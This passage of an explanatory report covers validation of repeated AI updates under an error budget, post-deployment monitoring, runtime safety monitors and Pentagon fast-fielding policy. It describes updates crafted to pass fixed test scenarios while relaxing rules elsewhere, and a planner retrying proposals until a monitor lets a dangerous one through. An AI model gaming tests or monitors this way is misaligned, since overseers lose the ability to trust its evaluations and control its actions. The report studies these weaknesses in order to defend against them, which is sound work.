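5. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
6. They deploy the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the old version stays in use.

The reference analysis reduces the computing needed because its false-positive rate is already known or bounded. Testers need to measure only how often the new version adds or removes a false claim. For an update that adds none, this can reduce the simulations needed from about 28,000 per scenario to about 1,400. Comparing every update with the same reference also keeps small losses from building up between versions.

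The confidence required in step 5 rises with every update. The total error budget is 0.5%, of which the reference analysis takes 0.1 points and the updates share the remaining 0.4. Update r receives:

share of update r = 0.4% × 6 ÷ (π² × r²)

Update 1's share is 0.243%, and update 10's is a hundredth of that, 0.00243%, or about 1 in 41,000. Each update uses up its share whether or not it passes, so a developer can't keep resubmitting at the same odds.

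The shares never add up to more than 0.4%, even over infinitely many updates. For every r from 2 upwards, 1/r² is smaller than 1/(r − 1) − 1/r. Adding these differences cancels everything except the leading 1, so the sum of all the 1/r² terms, including the first, is below 2. The exact sum is π²/6, or about 1.645, and the factor 6/π² in the formula scales it to 1. The first ten updates use about 94% of the budget. If every update had the same share, however small, the total would grow without limit. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same inverse-square budget for agents that modify themselves and reserves half of it for errors in calibrating the evaluator.

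### The theorem and its proof

Sun and colleagues prove that the check has at most a 0.5% chance of ever accepting a version whose false-positive rate exceeds 4.52% in any tested scenario. This holds for any number of updates, no matter who proposes them or how the proposer uses earlier results.

The proof bounds the risk from one bad update and then adds up the risks across all updates. Suppose update 10 has a false-positive rate of 6% in some scenario. It can pass only if its upper bound in that scenario is 4.52% or less, which is below the true rate. The testers constructed the bound so that the probability of it falling below the true rate is at most 0.00243%. The developer can't improve those odds, because the version was fixed before the testers drew the data. Extra scenarios don't improve them either, since the update must still pass in the scenario where it is bad. The probability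 that at least one bad update passes can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 0.4%. The remaining 0.1 points cover the possibility that the reference analysis is worse than the testers believe.

The 5% target for individual decisions follows from this. If every accepted version is within the limit, a decision in a covered scenario is a false positive at most 4.52% of the time. Even if every decision were wrong in the remaining 0.5% of cases, the overall probability of a false positive would be 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005, or about 5%.

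### Two experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decides whether a generic drug is bioequivalent to the original, which means it delivers nearly the same amount of the active substance to the body. A false positive is a claim of equivalence when the true ratio between the two drugs is at or beyond the regulatory limits, normally 0.80 and 1.25. The researchers simulated volunteers by resampling data from ten real studies, and added purely mathematical scenarios. The other agent reads the results of a 14-day experiment in a shopping app and decides whether to launch a new feature. A false positive here is launching a feature that doesn't increase the share of users who buy something.

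Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the developer in both experiments and proposed one update per round for ten rounds. The researchers ran each of five acceptance methods 20 times. They also ran an "oracle", which accepted an update only if separate, very large simulations showed that it was a real improvement and stayed within the error limit. The table gives each method's power, the share of real effects that the final agent detects, as a percentage of the oracle's.

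| Method | Highest false-positive rate, drugs | Power, drugs | Highest false-positive rate, shop | Power, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 9.8% | 129% | 18.3% | 107% |
| Accept any gain in power | 9.8% | 134% | 81.7% | 255% |
| Stored set of simulations | 6.0% | 90% | 4.4% | 98% |
| Menu of settings tested in advance | 4.5% | 52% | 4.3% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 4.5% | 82% | 4.4% | 96% |

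The agents with figures above 100% detected more real effects because they had become more likely to claim any effect, real or not, like the POPPER agent after the switch to Claude Haiku. One accepted version of the shop agent would have launched a useless feature four times out of five.

One run with the shop agent shows how a developer can learn from refusals. Claude proposed checking the results every day and launching as soon as they looked good. The testers refused this rule, with an upper bound of 17%, because it allows 14 opportunities for a good result by chance instead of one. Claude later wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on extremely strong evidence and slightly tightened the final test to compensate. That rule passed with a bound of 4.16%.

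The comparison with the stored simulations is less decisive than it looks, because it doesn't show that reusing the data did any harm. In the drug experiment, this method accepted a version above 5% in 4 of the 20 runs because the stored set lacked the scenarios in which those versions failed. The missing scenarios involved drugs whose effects vary by about 30% within the same person. In the shop experiment, where the stored scenarios happened to expose all the harmful updates, the method did slightly better than continual validation.

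Each run also had only ten updates, so the case for an unlimited series depends on the theorem. Continual validation accepted no bad version in 20 runs of each experiment, but for each agent that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the scenarios that the testers simulate. When the researchers tried the drug agent in 690 other scenarios, its false-positive rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of them and reached 5.8%. In all the scenarios that exceeded 5%, volunteers with unusually high or low first measurements were more likely to drop out, a pattern the validation scenarios hadn't included.

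A developer could exploit such gaps deliberately. The researchers wrote four updates that worked properly with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, the numbers used in the fixed scenarios, but relaxed the rules at some or all other numbers. Continual validation accepted all four in each of three runs, and the false-positive rate reached 9.8%. When the testers also drew new scenarios at random after each freeze, the testers rejected all four. This protects against gaps within the range the scenarios are drawn from, but the unusual pattern of dropouts was outside that range too.

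The method also doesn't limit errors that nobody measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows mathematically that updates can raise a measured score in every round while the true score falls. An error budget wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy.

Running a language model hundreds of thousands of times can also be too expensive. A full session of the drug agent cost about $1.50, so 500,000 simulated studies in a single scenario would have cost about $750,000. The researchers avoided this expense by letting the model choose only among fixed procedures and having ordinary code compute the decision. The testers then needed to check only that code, which took about 18 minutes per update on one graphics processor. A later change of model needs no new validation as long as the software enforces the same choices.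 But this doesn't work for a chatbot or the drone's detector, where the learned model itself produces the answer.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) raises a more basic objection. If good and bad updates have overlapping test results, a stricter test rejects more of both. With a budget that shrinks as fast as 1/r², the expected number of good updates accepted stays finite, however long the series continues. In one example, a test limited to letting in at most one bad update on average over a million steps would accept at most about 87 good ones. Scrivens proposes accepting only updates with a mathematical proof of safety, which so far works for limited changes to small models.

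The two results are compatible because Scrivens assumes that the test stays equally informative, whereas Sun and colleagues can simulate more data for later updates. They don't need much more, since an update that adds no false claims needs about 1,400 simulations per scenario if it comes first and about 4,050 if it is the thousandth. The series can therefore continue as long as testers can keep increasing the supply of fresh data, which is easy with a simulator but much harder with patients or test flights.

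### What the drone would need

Sun and colleagues write that using the method in another field requires a fully specified decision rule and a simulator for the cases in which a positive decision would be wrong. The drone meets the first requirement, because its model, confidence threshold and code for combining flags can all be frozen and run on recorded video. The library of reference images would also have to be frozen, so a soldier's new photograph of a tractor could not be added until the next update.

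The simulator is the obstacle, because the theorem assumes that simulated cases follow the same distribution as real ones and that the system can't tell them apart. Generated snow without glare or camera noise doesn't meet those assumptions. Until simulators improve, the army would need real footage, recorded after each version of the system was frozen and kept from the contractor until the test was over. Someone would also have to establish what was actually at each site.

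Suppose the army wants wrong marks at no more than 1% of sites and accepts a 5% total chance of approving any future update that exceeds that limit. Each update must then have a smaller chance of being wrongly approved, so the 3/n rule has to be adjusted to require a longer run without mistakes.

| Update | Share of the 5% budget | Sites needed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 |
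| 10 | 0.03% | 806 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 1,265 |

If 300 sites take two weeks, the 806 sites needed for update 10 would take more than five weeks of flying. Good updates would often fail too, because a model that was wrong at 0.1% of sites would have only a 45% chance of getting through all 806 without a mistake. The testers could allow a few mistakes, but they would then need even more sites.

These figures are for a single set of conditions. The army would need 348 sites for each of the drone's 18 combinations of ground, concealment and light to support the same limit in all of them, or 6,264 sites for the first update alone. It could record most of these during ordinary flights, but recordings of snow at dusk would take a while to collect. Missed vehicles and false alarms would also need separate limits. Even then, the guarantee would not apply if the enemy started hiding trucks in barns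 or analysts stopped trusting the flags.

The army could more realistically use such a check between field trials, much as Feng and colleagues suggested in 2019 for medical software. For example, the contractor might release an update every three months under an error budget, and the unit might repeat the full trial each year. Restoring the budget after each trial would keep the quarterly tests short but give up the lifetime limit. With a new 5% budget each year, the chance of accepting at least one bad update over ten years could reach about 40%, and the army would rely on the annual trials to catch it.

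## What can monitoring in use find, and what should happen when it does?

The unit could fly with a bad update for most of a year if the army relied only on annual trials to catch it. The army can often catch it sooner by introducing each update gradually and checking the results on real missions.

### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose the army has 20 drones and the contractor delivers a retrained detector. A cautious release could go like this:

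1. *Shadow mode.* The new model processes live video alongside the old one, but nobody sees its flags.
2. *Limited release.* One drone switches to the new model, and the analysts use its flags.
3. *Comparison.* The army compares the error rates of the two versions over the same weeks.
4. *Wider release.* If the results are good, five drones switch and later all 20, with a waiting period in between.
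5. *Rollback.* If the results are bad at any point, the drones return to the old version, which stays installed.

Hospitals already use shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that first ran with its results hidden from radiologists. The team reviewed the results and used them to prepare a safety case under an NHS standard. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live data reflects the hospital's real mix of patients and equipment, which older data may not. But shadow mode can't show how people react to results they never see. For example, the army could count the new model's extra false alarms but couldn't learn whether they tire the analysts. The method lacks formal guidance in healthcare, and *Clinical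 AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, reports that such trials vary a good deal.

A limited release keeps the damage small. If the new model marks 3% of sites wrongly instead of 1%, and only one drone in 20 uses it, the fleet's overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. But evidence also arrives more slowly.

The two versions need to fly in the same weeks because otherwise any difference between them could be due to the weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, the army would have to check about 765 sites with each version. Shadow mode requires fewer checks because, as with replayed recordings, the army only has to check the sites where the two models disagree. The comparison must also measure the right thing, which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did not.

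Staged release can still miss faults. Anthropic normally gives a change to a small "canary" group first, but this didn't reveal the three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. A later change to how traffic was distributed made the routing error much more common, which a canary trial in early August could hardly have shown. After Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods", or waiting times before a wider release, for any change that might make the model less capable.

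A rollback requires the complete old version, including its settings and stored data, and it helps only if the update caused the problem. If the drone is missing trucks because snow has fallen, the old model may miss them too. But the developer doesn't have to prove the cause before rolling back. In September 2025 Anthropic rolled back a faulty change to the software that selects tokens for two of its models. It then did the same for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers hadn't been able to reproduce the fault in that model.

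### Changed inputs, changed outputs and changed error rates

Monitoring can look for three kinds of change, but only a changed error rate shows directly that the software is wrong more often.

| What has changed | How to detect it | Example from the drone | Are correct answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare recent images with those from the trial | Snow in half of the video | No |
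| Outputs | Compare how often the software gives each answer | Flags on 8% of images instead of 5% | No |
| Error rate | Check a sample of the answers | Wrong marks at 3% of sites instead of 1% | Yes |

A computer can easily monitor inputs and outputs for every image, but the results are ambiguous. More flags could mean more false alarms or more trucks. Errors can also increase without changing the number of flags, as they would if snow made the detector miss ten trucks and flag ten haystacks instead. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients, while direct monitoring needs correct answers that hospitals may not have.

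Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring system that doesn't need correct answers to compare outputs against. They simulated deployment by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images at two NHS trusts. To monitor inputs, the system used a neural network to convert each X-ray into numbers and picked out unusual images, most of which had quality problems that staff could fix. To monitor outputs, it tracked how often each tool reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. It looked for a doubling or halving of the odds that a finding was reported, and found few such changes.

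The researchers set each output alarm to have a 5% chance of going off by mistake. A tool that reported ten findings would need 20 alarms, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each, so about one false alarm would be normal. The researchers could report input and output results for only one trust, because the system kept its raw data for only 30 days and they tried to collect the second trust's data after that.

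The third part of the study measured how often radiology staff accepted the tools' results over ten sessions in three months. Acceptance stayed stable at one trust but rose at the other, which Luis and colleagues interpret as growing automation bias, or overreliance on the software. That's plausible, but the staff may instead have come to understand the tool better, and it's hard to tell which without correct answers to check the results against.

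To measure the error rate, someone has to find out what was really there. When radiologists read every X-ray themselves, a hospital can compare their reports with the software's. If the software reports "normal" X-rays on its own, the hospital has no radiologist's report to compare, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of them. The army would likewise have to send patrols or another aircraft to a random sample of sites, including some marked "clear". If it checked only the flagged vehicles, it would not learn how many the software had missed.

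### How long could a decline go unnoticed?

Suppose the drone's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The army checks a random sample of sites and keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each wrong mark adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, and each correct one subtracts about 0.02. On average, the score falls while the error rate is 1% and rises once it reaches 3%. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 1%, this is about 4.61.

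The score's average rise per checked site is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new error rate p₁ from the old rate p₀:

KL = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here KL is about 0.0132, so the number of checked sites before the alarm is roughly:

ln(1/α) ÷ KL = 4.61 ÷ 0.0132 ≈ 350

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derives this ratio as a lower limit on the delay when α is very small, so a better test wouldn't shorten the delay much.

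If the army could check only one site in 20, the drone would search about 7,000 sites before the alarm went off. At 300 sites every two weeks, that would take one unit about 47 weeks. By then the software would have marked about 210 sites wrongly, 140 more than at the old rate. The alarm would come too late to warn a patrol that had already driven past a farmyard wrongly marked "clear".

| New error rate | Sites checked before the alarm | Sites searched, if one in 20 is checked | Extra wrong marks before the alarm |
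|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | About 4,200 | About 84,000 | About 420 |
| 3% | About 350 | About 7,000 | About 140 |
| 10% | About 32 | About 640 | About 58 |

Small declines therefore do more harm in total before anyone notices them. The table's figures also depend on the army designing the score for the right new error rate. A score designed to detect an error rate of 3% would usually not trigger an alarm if the actual rate were 1.5%, because the score would still fall on average.

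A decline also takes longer to detect if it begins later. After 1,000 checked sites at the old rate, the score would be around −9, and it would take about 700 more sites at 3% just to get back to zero. Testers can avoid this delay with a cumulative-sum chart, the type Luis and colleagues used, which resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. But such a chart will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, in this case after an average of 10,000 or more checked sites.

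Detection is harder still when a contractor releases a new model every three months, because one unit would check fewer than 100 sites with each version. If 20 units pooled their results, they would get through the 7,000 sites in just over two weeks, but the number of wrong marks before the alarm would be the same. Checking a larger share of the sites is better because it reduces both the time and the harm.

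Even then, the alarm would usually go off only after about ten wrong marks among the checked sites, and never after fewer than five. That delay may be acceptable for a reconnaissance drone whose output analysts review. If a single failure could crash an aircraft, the operator needs something that prevents the failure.

### What monitoring has caught and missed

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that has put 17 of its own image-analysis programs into use. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Each program starts with a limited release and a trial with volunteer radiologists. After the full release, staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures, check weekly trends and hold a full review every year.

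The simplest measure, how often each program ran, worked well. When weekly runs of two programs fell to zero, the team noticed from an email and a chart. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software stopped sending them to the program. Before the hospital introduced formal monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

A gradual decline was harder to spot. One program outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build 3D images. When it worked, the specialists took a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 when they had to start from scratch. The program's monthly rate of technical failures rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it included earlier months with fewer failures. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The team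 discovered only at the annual review that new scanners were producing images too large for the program. The team then stopped sending it the largest images and began work on a new model.

These failures were easy to recognise because the program produced no output. An outline of the wrong artery would have been harder to catch, and Cook and colleagues still rely on people to report such errors.

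AI companies have also depended on users' reports. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the 2025 faults. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which slowed the investigation. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

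Users who keep good logs can sometimes detect a change in a hosted model's behaviour without access to its weights. During the 2026 decline, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account didn't confirm everything in her analysis, but it described similar symptoms.

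Many organisations do much less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring them after release.

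### NIST's study of monitoring

NIST asked practitioners why monitoring is difficult. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants in total, and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What it checks | A question for the drone |
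|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still find trucks? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Does the video link keep failing? |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Do analysts still reject false alarms? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Has someone tampered with the reference images? |
| Compliance | Laws, rules and standards | Does the unit use it only as approved? |
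| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do wrong marks put local farmers in danger? |

Participants complained that monitoring methods lack trusted standards. They often didn't know what to measure, how large a change should trigger action, or what to do after an alarm. Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

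A hospital that uses a hosted model can't inspect it, and the model's developer may not know what the hospital uses it for. Privacy rules and contracts can stop them from sharing logs. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

Companies also have incentives not to monitor. Monitoring costs money, competitors may release products faster without it, and a company that reports an incident may face legal trouble. Some obstacles come from procedures meant to protect people. One participant described waiting months for permission to begin a field study, even though the study was exempt from human-subjects rules.

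The report collects opinions and published findings but doesn't test any monitoring method, so it can't show which of these problems matters most. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. This may mean that researchers are neglecting problems that practitioners meet every day.

### Keeping the approval itself current

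An alarm is of little use if nobody has to act on it. One remedy is to link the approval to an assurance case, which is like a safety case but covers everything that makes a system acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the drone's case includes the claim that the software marks no more than 1% of sites wrongly. If winter checks show a rate of 3% in snow, the claim is false there, and the army must restrict the drone to snow-free areas until the contractor fixes the software.

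Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes detailed rules for this. Each piece of evidence has a record of the exact version tested, the conditions, a date for review and, optionally, an expiry date. The approval can't outlast any evidence that it depends on. The record also lists the components that the evidence depends on, and how strongly, so that a change affects only the relevant evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
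|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

The drone's detection results depend critically on the model, so a major retraining would invalidate them, but the tests of its radio range could remain valid. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes "unresolved", which Srivastava insists doesn't mean safe. The responsible authority must then review the approval. It can let the system continue, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, require repairs or stop its use.

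A restriction must also address the actual danger. If the software misses every missile launcher, using it on only 5% of missions makes the harm rarer but doesn't protect the soldiers on those missions. For severe harms, Srivastava requires a control outside the model that has been shown to prevent the harm from reaching people. A limited release alone would not satisfy this rule.

Under the scheme, someone must still judge whether a retraining is minor or major before measuring its effect. The scheme also has no rule for many small changes that add up, although Srivastava recommends setting a limit. The only demonstration so far uses an invented customer-refund agent, and Srivastava says no part of the scheme has been validated in practice.

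*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers define in advance what each component must deliver to the others. If a new component meets the same definition, they may not have to verify the whole system again. This would work better for a radio than for a detector that has to recognise trucks, because nobody can fully specify what a truck looks like.

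Organisations have tried some simpler parts of these ideas. Security authorisations expire, the NHS team used results from shadow mode in a safety case, and the Mayo Clinic's annual reviews are compulsory. The clinic also formally retired one program after its runs had fallen to zero, because a suitable replacement was already in use. For pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspending a system when safety is threatened and, where necessary, revalidating it before restarting. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

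### Independent safety limits

For some dangers, engineers can build in a safeguard that acts before harm occurs. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the problem of safely testing and updating complex controllers. It combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when danger approaches. The simple controller might brake a car or make a drone hover. According to *GURU* (2026), researchers have extended the approach to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

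Suppose the drone's contractor adds an AI route planner. A monitor checks each proposed route, and if the route comes too close to a hill, a simple autopilot makes the drone climb and fly home. The army would like to approve the monitor and the autopilot once, then let the contractor replace the planner freely.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is justified. The planner must have no way around the monitor, and the autopilot must be able to recover from any situation that the monitor allows. The monitor also has to cope with repeated attempts. If the planner keeps proposing different routes until one passes, the risk adds up as it does with repeated bad updates. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous routes and its errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten dangerous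 proposals and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues therefore have the monitor work out the complete set of actions it will allow before the planner chooses, and they limit the probability that this set contains any dangerous action. They prove that the resulting safety limit holds for any planner, even a malicious one. Performance still needs testing after each update, because a bad planner could make the drone turn back on every mission.

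The limit adds up the risk at every step, so a long flight needs a very reliable monitor. The limit also depends on what the sensors can detect. Suppose the sensor readings from a clear path and from one with a thin power cable overlap by 90%. If the monitor may let the drone fly into the cable at most 5% of the time, it must refuse the clear path at least 85% of the time. Retraining cannot fix this without better sensor information.

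Existing safety filters also tend to cover only immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they concentrate on risks such as collisions and leaving the road, not on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. For example, the drone could avoid every hill but run out of battery before it reached the farmyard.

### Systems with no simple fallback

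The drone's detector has no safe default equivalent to hovering. Marking every uncertain site "occupied" would send patrols on long detours, while marking them all "clear" could send patrols into an ambush. To identify the detector's errors, a monitor would also have to establish whether a truck was there. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties can't be monitored during operation because they depend on hidden facts or future events. A second copy of the detector wouldn't help either, because it would have the same faults. *GURU* reports that this is the main worry about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, where the established defence is to use different designs.

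A chatbot can refuse to answer or refer the user to a person, but this isn't always safe. Someone who asks what to do after taking too many tablets may be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one. The software would also need to detect when its answer is unreliable, and a model that is confidently wrong gives no sign of this.

In these cases the fallback is usually people doing the work without the software. The Mayo Clinic's specialists could still outline arteries themselves, although it took them more than twice as long. The army's analysts could go back to watching all the video. This works only while the organisation keeps enough trained people. An army that had reassigned most of its analysts because the software worked well could no longer switch it off safely.

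## Can testing keep up when the newest models must be fielded within 30 days?

Staged releases and monitoring take weeks or months. But under its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), the Pentagon aims to have the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

The 30-day target doesn't apply to purpose-built software such as the drone's vehicle detector, which the contractor never releases to the public. But suppose the drone's ground station also uses a commercial language model to turn the analysts' confirmed sightings into a written report for the commander. Each time the supplier released a new model, the army would have about a month to put it into service.

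### The January 2026 strategy

Under the strategy, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) must agree on a delivery schedule with suppliers that makes deployment within 30 days possible. The ability to deploy that quickly also becomes a primary criterion for buying models. Taken literally, the strategy only requires the department to be *able* to deploy each new model within that time, so nobody has to install one that performs badly. But officials will feel pressure to deploy quickly, because deployment speed is a focus of the monthly reports on the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects".

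A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, so the laws on operational testing of major programmes stay in force. The board could presumably waive the AI testing manual's rules on withheld test data or on retesting, because the manual is department policy. The drone programme is probably too small to fall under the testing laws, so a waiver could remove most of its testing requirements.

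The strategy mentions test and evaluation once, in a list of areas where Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers". This could mean removing obstacles that slow testers down, such as a shortage of data, or it could mean that Hegseth considers testing itself a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning.

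The argument for this is that military AI is a race, and the side that learns faster will win. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using models "months or years old" gives up an advantage. On this view, the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding models with "imperfect alignment", which may not always behave as intended. It should put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback within days, and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Hegseth had already made a similar case for weapons in general in a November 2025 speech, quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

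This argument is serious because soldiers who wait two years for a useful tool are in danger in the meantime, and test reports don't include those losses. But the strategy gives no figures for either risk, and the balance surely depends on the use. The same 30-day target applies to a model that summarises maintenance manuals and one that writes reports used to decide where a patrol goes. A mistake in a manual summary usually wastes some of a mechanic's time, so early access is worth having, but one confident error about a farmyard when planning a patrol could kill people.

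### What the June 2026 memorandum adds

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs agencies to make frontier models available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum also mandates deployment within a month, but that deadline appears only in the January strategy.

The most important provision for testing requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and describe the aim as "no 'kill switches'". The provision would also help with hosted models that change while keeping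 the same name. The supplier of the report-writing model would have to announce an update and wait for permission.

However, the memorandum doesn't define "materially". It requires testing in general, but doesn't require the new version to be tested before a change is approved. The provision also doesn't apply to updates that the department itself requests, which are the ones the January strategy speeds up.

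Several deadlines have now passed.

| What was due | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | July 9, 2026 | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | September 3, 2026 | No revised text appears to be public |
| Standard methods for testing AI, submitted for review | October 3, 2026 | Unclear |
| A testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, all authorised by Congress | Before mid-August 2026 | None existed in mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry |

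Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies delivered the test methods, because two senior White House officials review them before any publication and some may be classified. The methods matter for a 30-day schedule because testers who have to develop one after each release will use up the month before they test anything.

Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. The Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the memorandum brings the testing in-house. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the policy is more continuity than change and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

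### Who is left to do the testing

In-house testing needs staff, and the Pentagon has cut the office best placed to oversee it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large staff reduction at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Defense News reports the number of authorised posts, while Military Times reports the number of people who worked there.

| | Before the order | Under the order |
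|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Staff | 82 civilians and 12 military | 30 civilians, 15 military and one senior leader |

Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant work not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision dangerous and wanted it reversed. By September 2025, staffing had recovered somewhat, to 45 positions.

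In June 2026 GAO reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The audit identified this as a risk but reported no case of it.

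The oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. That works out to about 3.2 programmes per civilian employee before the staff cuts and 3.8 after, a smaller rise in workload than the cuts alone would have caused. The office seems to have absorbed much of its lost capacity by overseeing fewer programmes.

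The gap is widest for systems in the "middle tier" of acquisition, which lets the services develop prototypes and field them quickly. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, and action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although the office built up new units for cyber and space.

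The department gave GAO only technical comments on these findings. GAO made no recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. DOT&E was also due to give Congress its own account of the cuts but had not submitted it by May.

In October the auditors examined CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Seven of its ten posts were empty in February. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the posts during a restructuring. The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 to August 2025 and still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible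 AI were unfinished.

In four of the ten AI projects GAO surveyed, officials said none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in four they had not identified any operational risks. Ten projects are too few to represent the at least 378 AI uses the department has counted. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so it can't show the effects of the 30-day target.

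The department agreed to both of GAO's October recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but GAO gives no date for completion. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office can move much more quickly now that it has joined the research and engineering branch. That may well be true of deployment, but joining the branch does not fill the vacant posts.

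### Is a single test before deployment obsolete?

Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that the Pentagon had to clear away many old barriers, but they argue that it hasn't built the capacity to test the AI systems now coming through. Older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, so a single round of testing could be enough. Generative models do many tasks and change every few months, so Kane and Chaudhry consider the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete. They say the department relies on benchmarks from the vendors and can't independently check the results.

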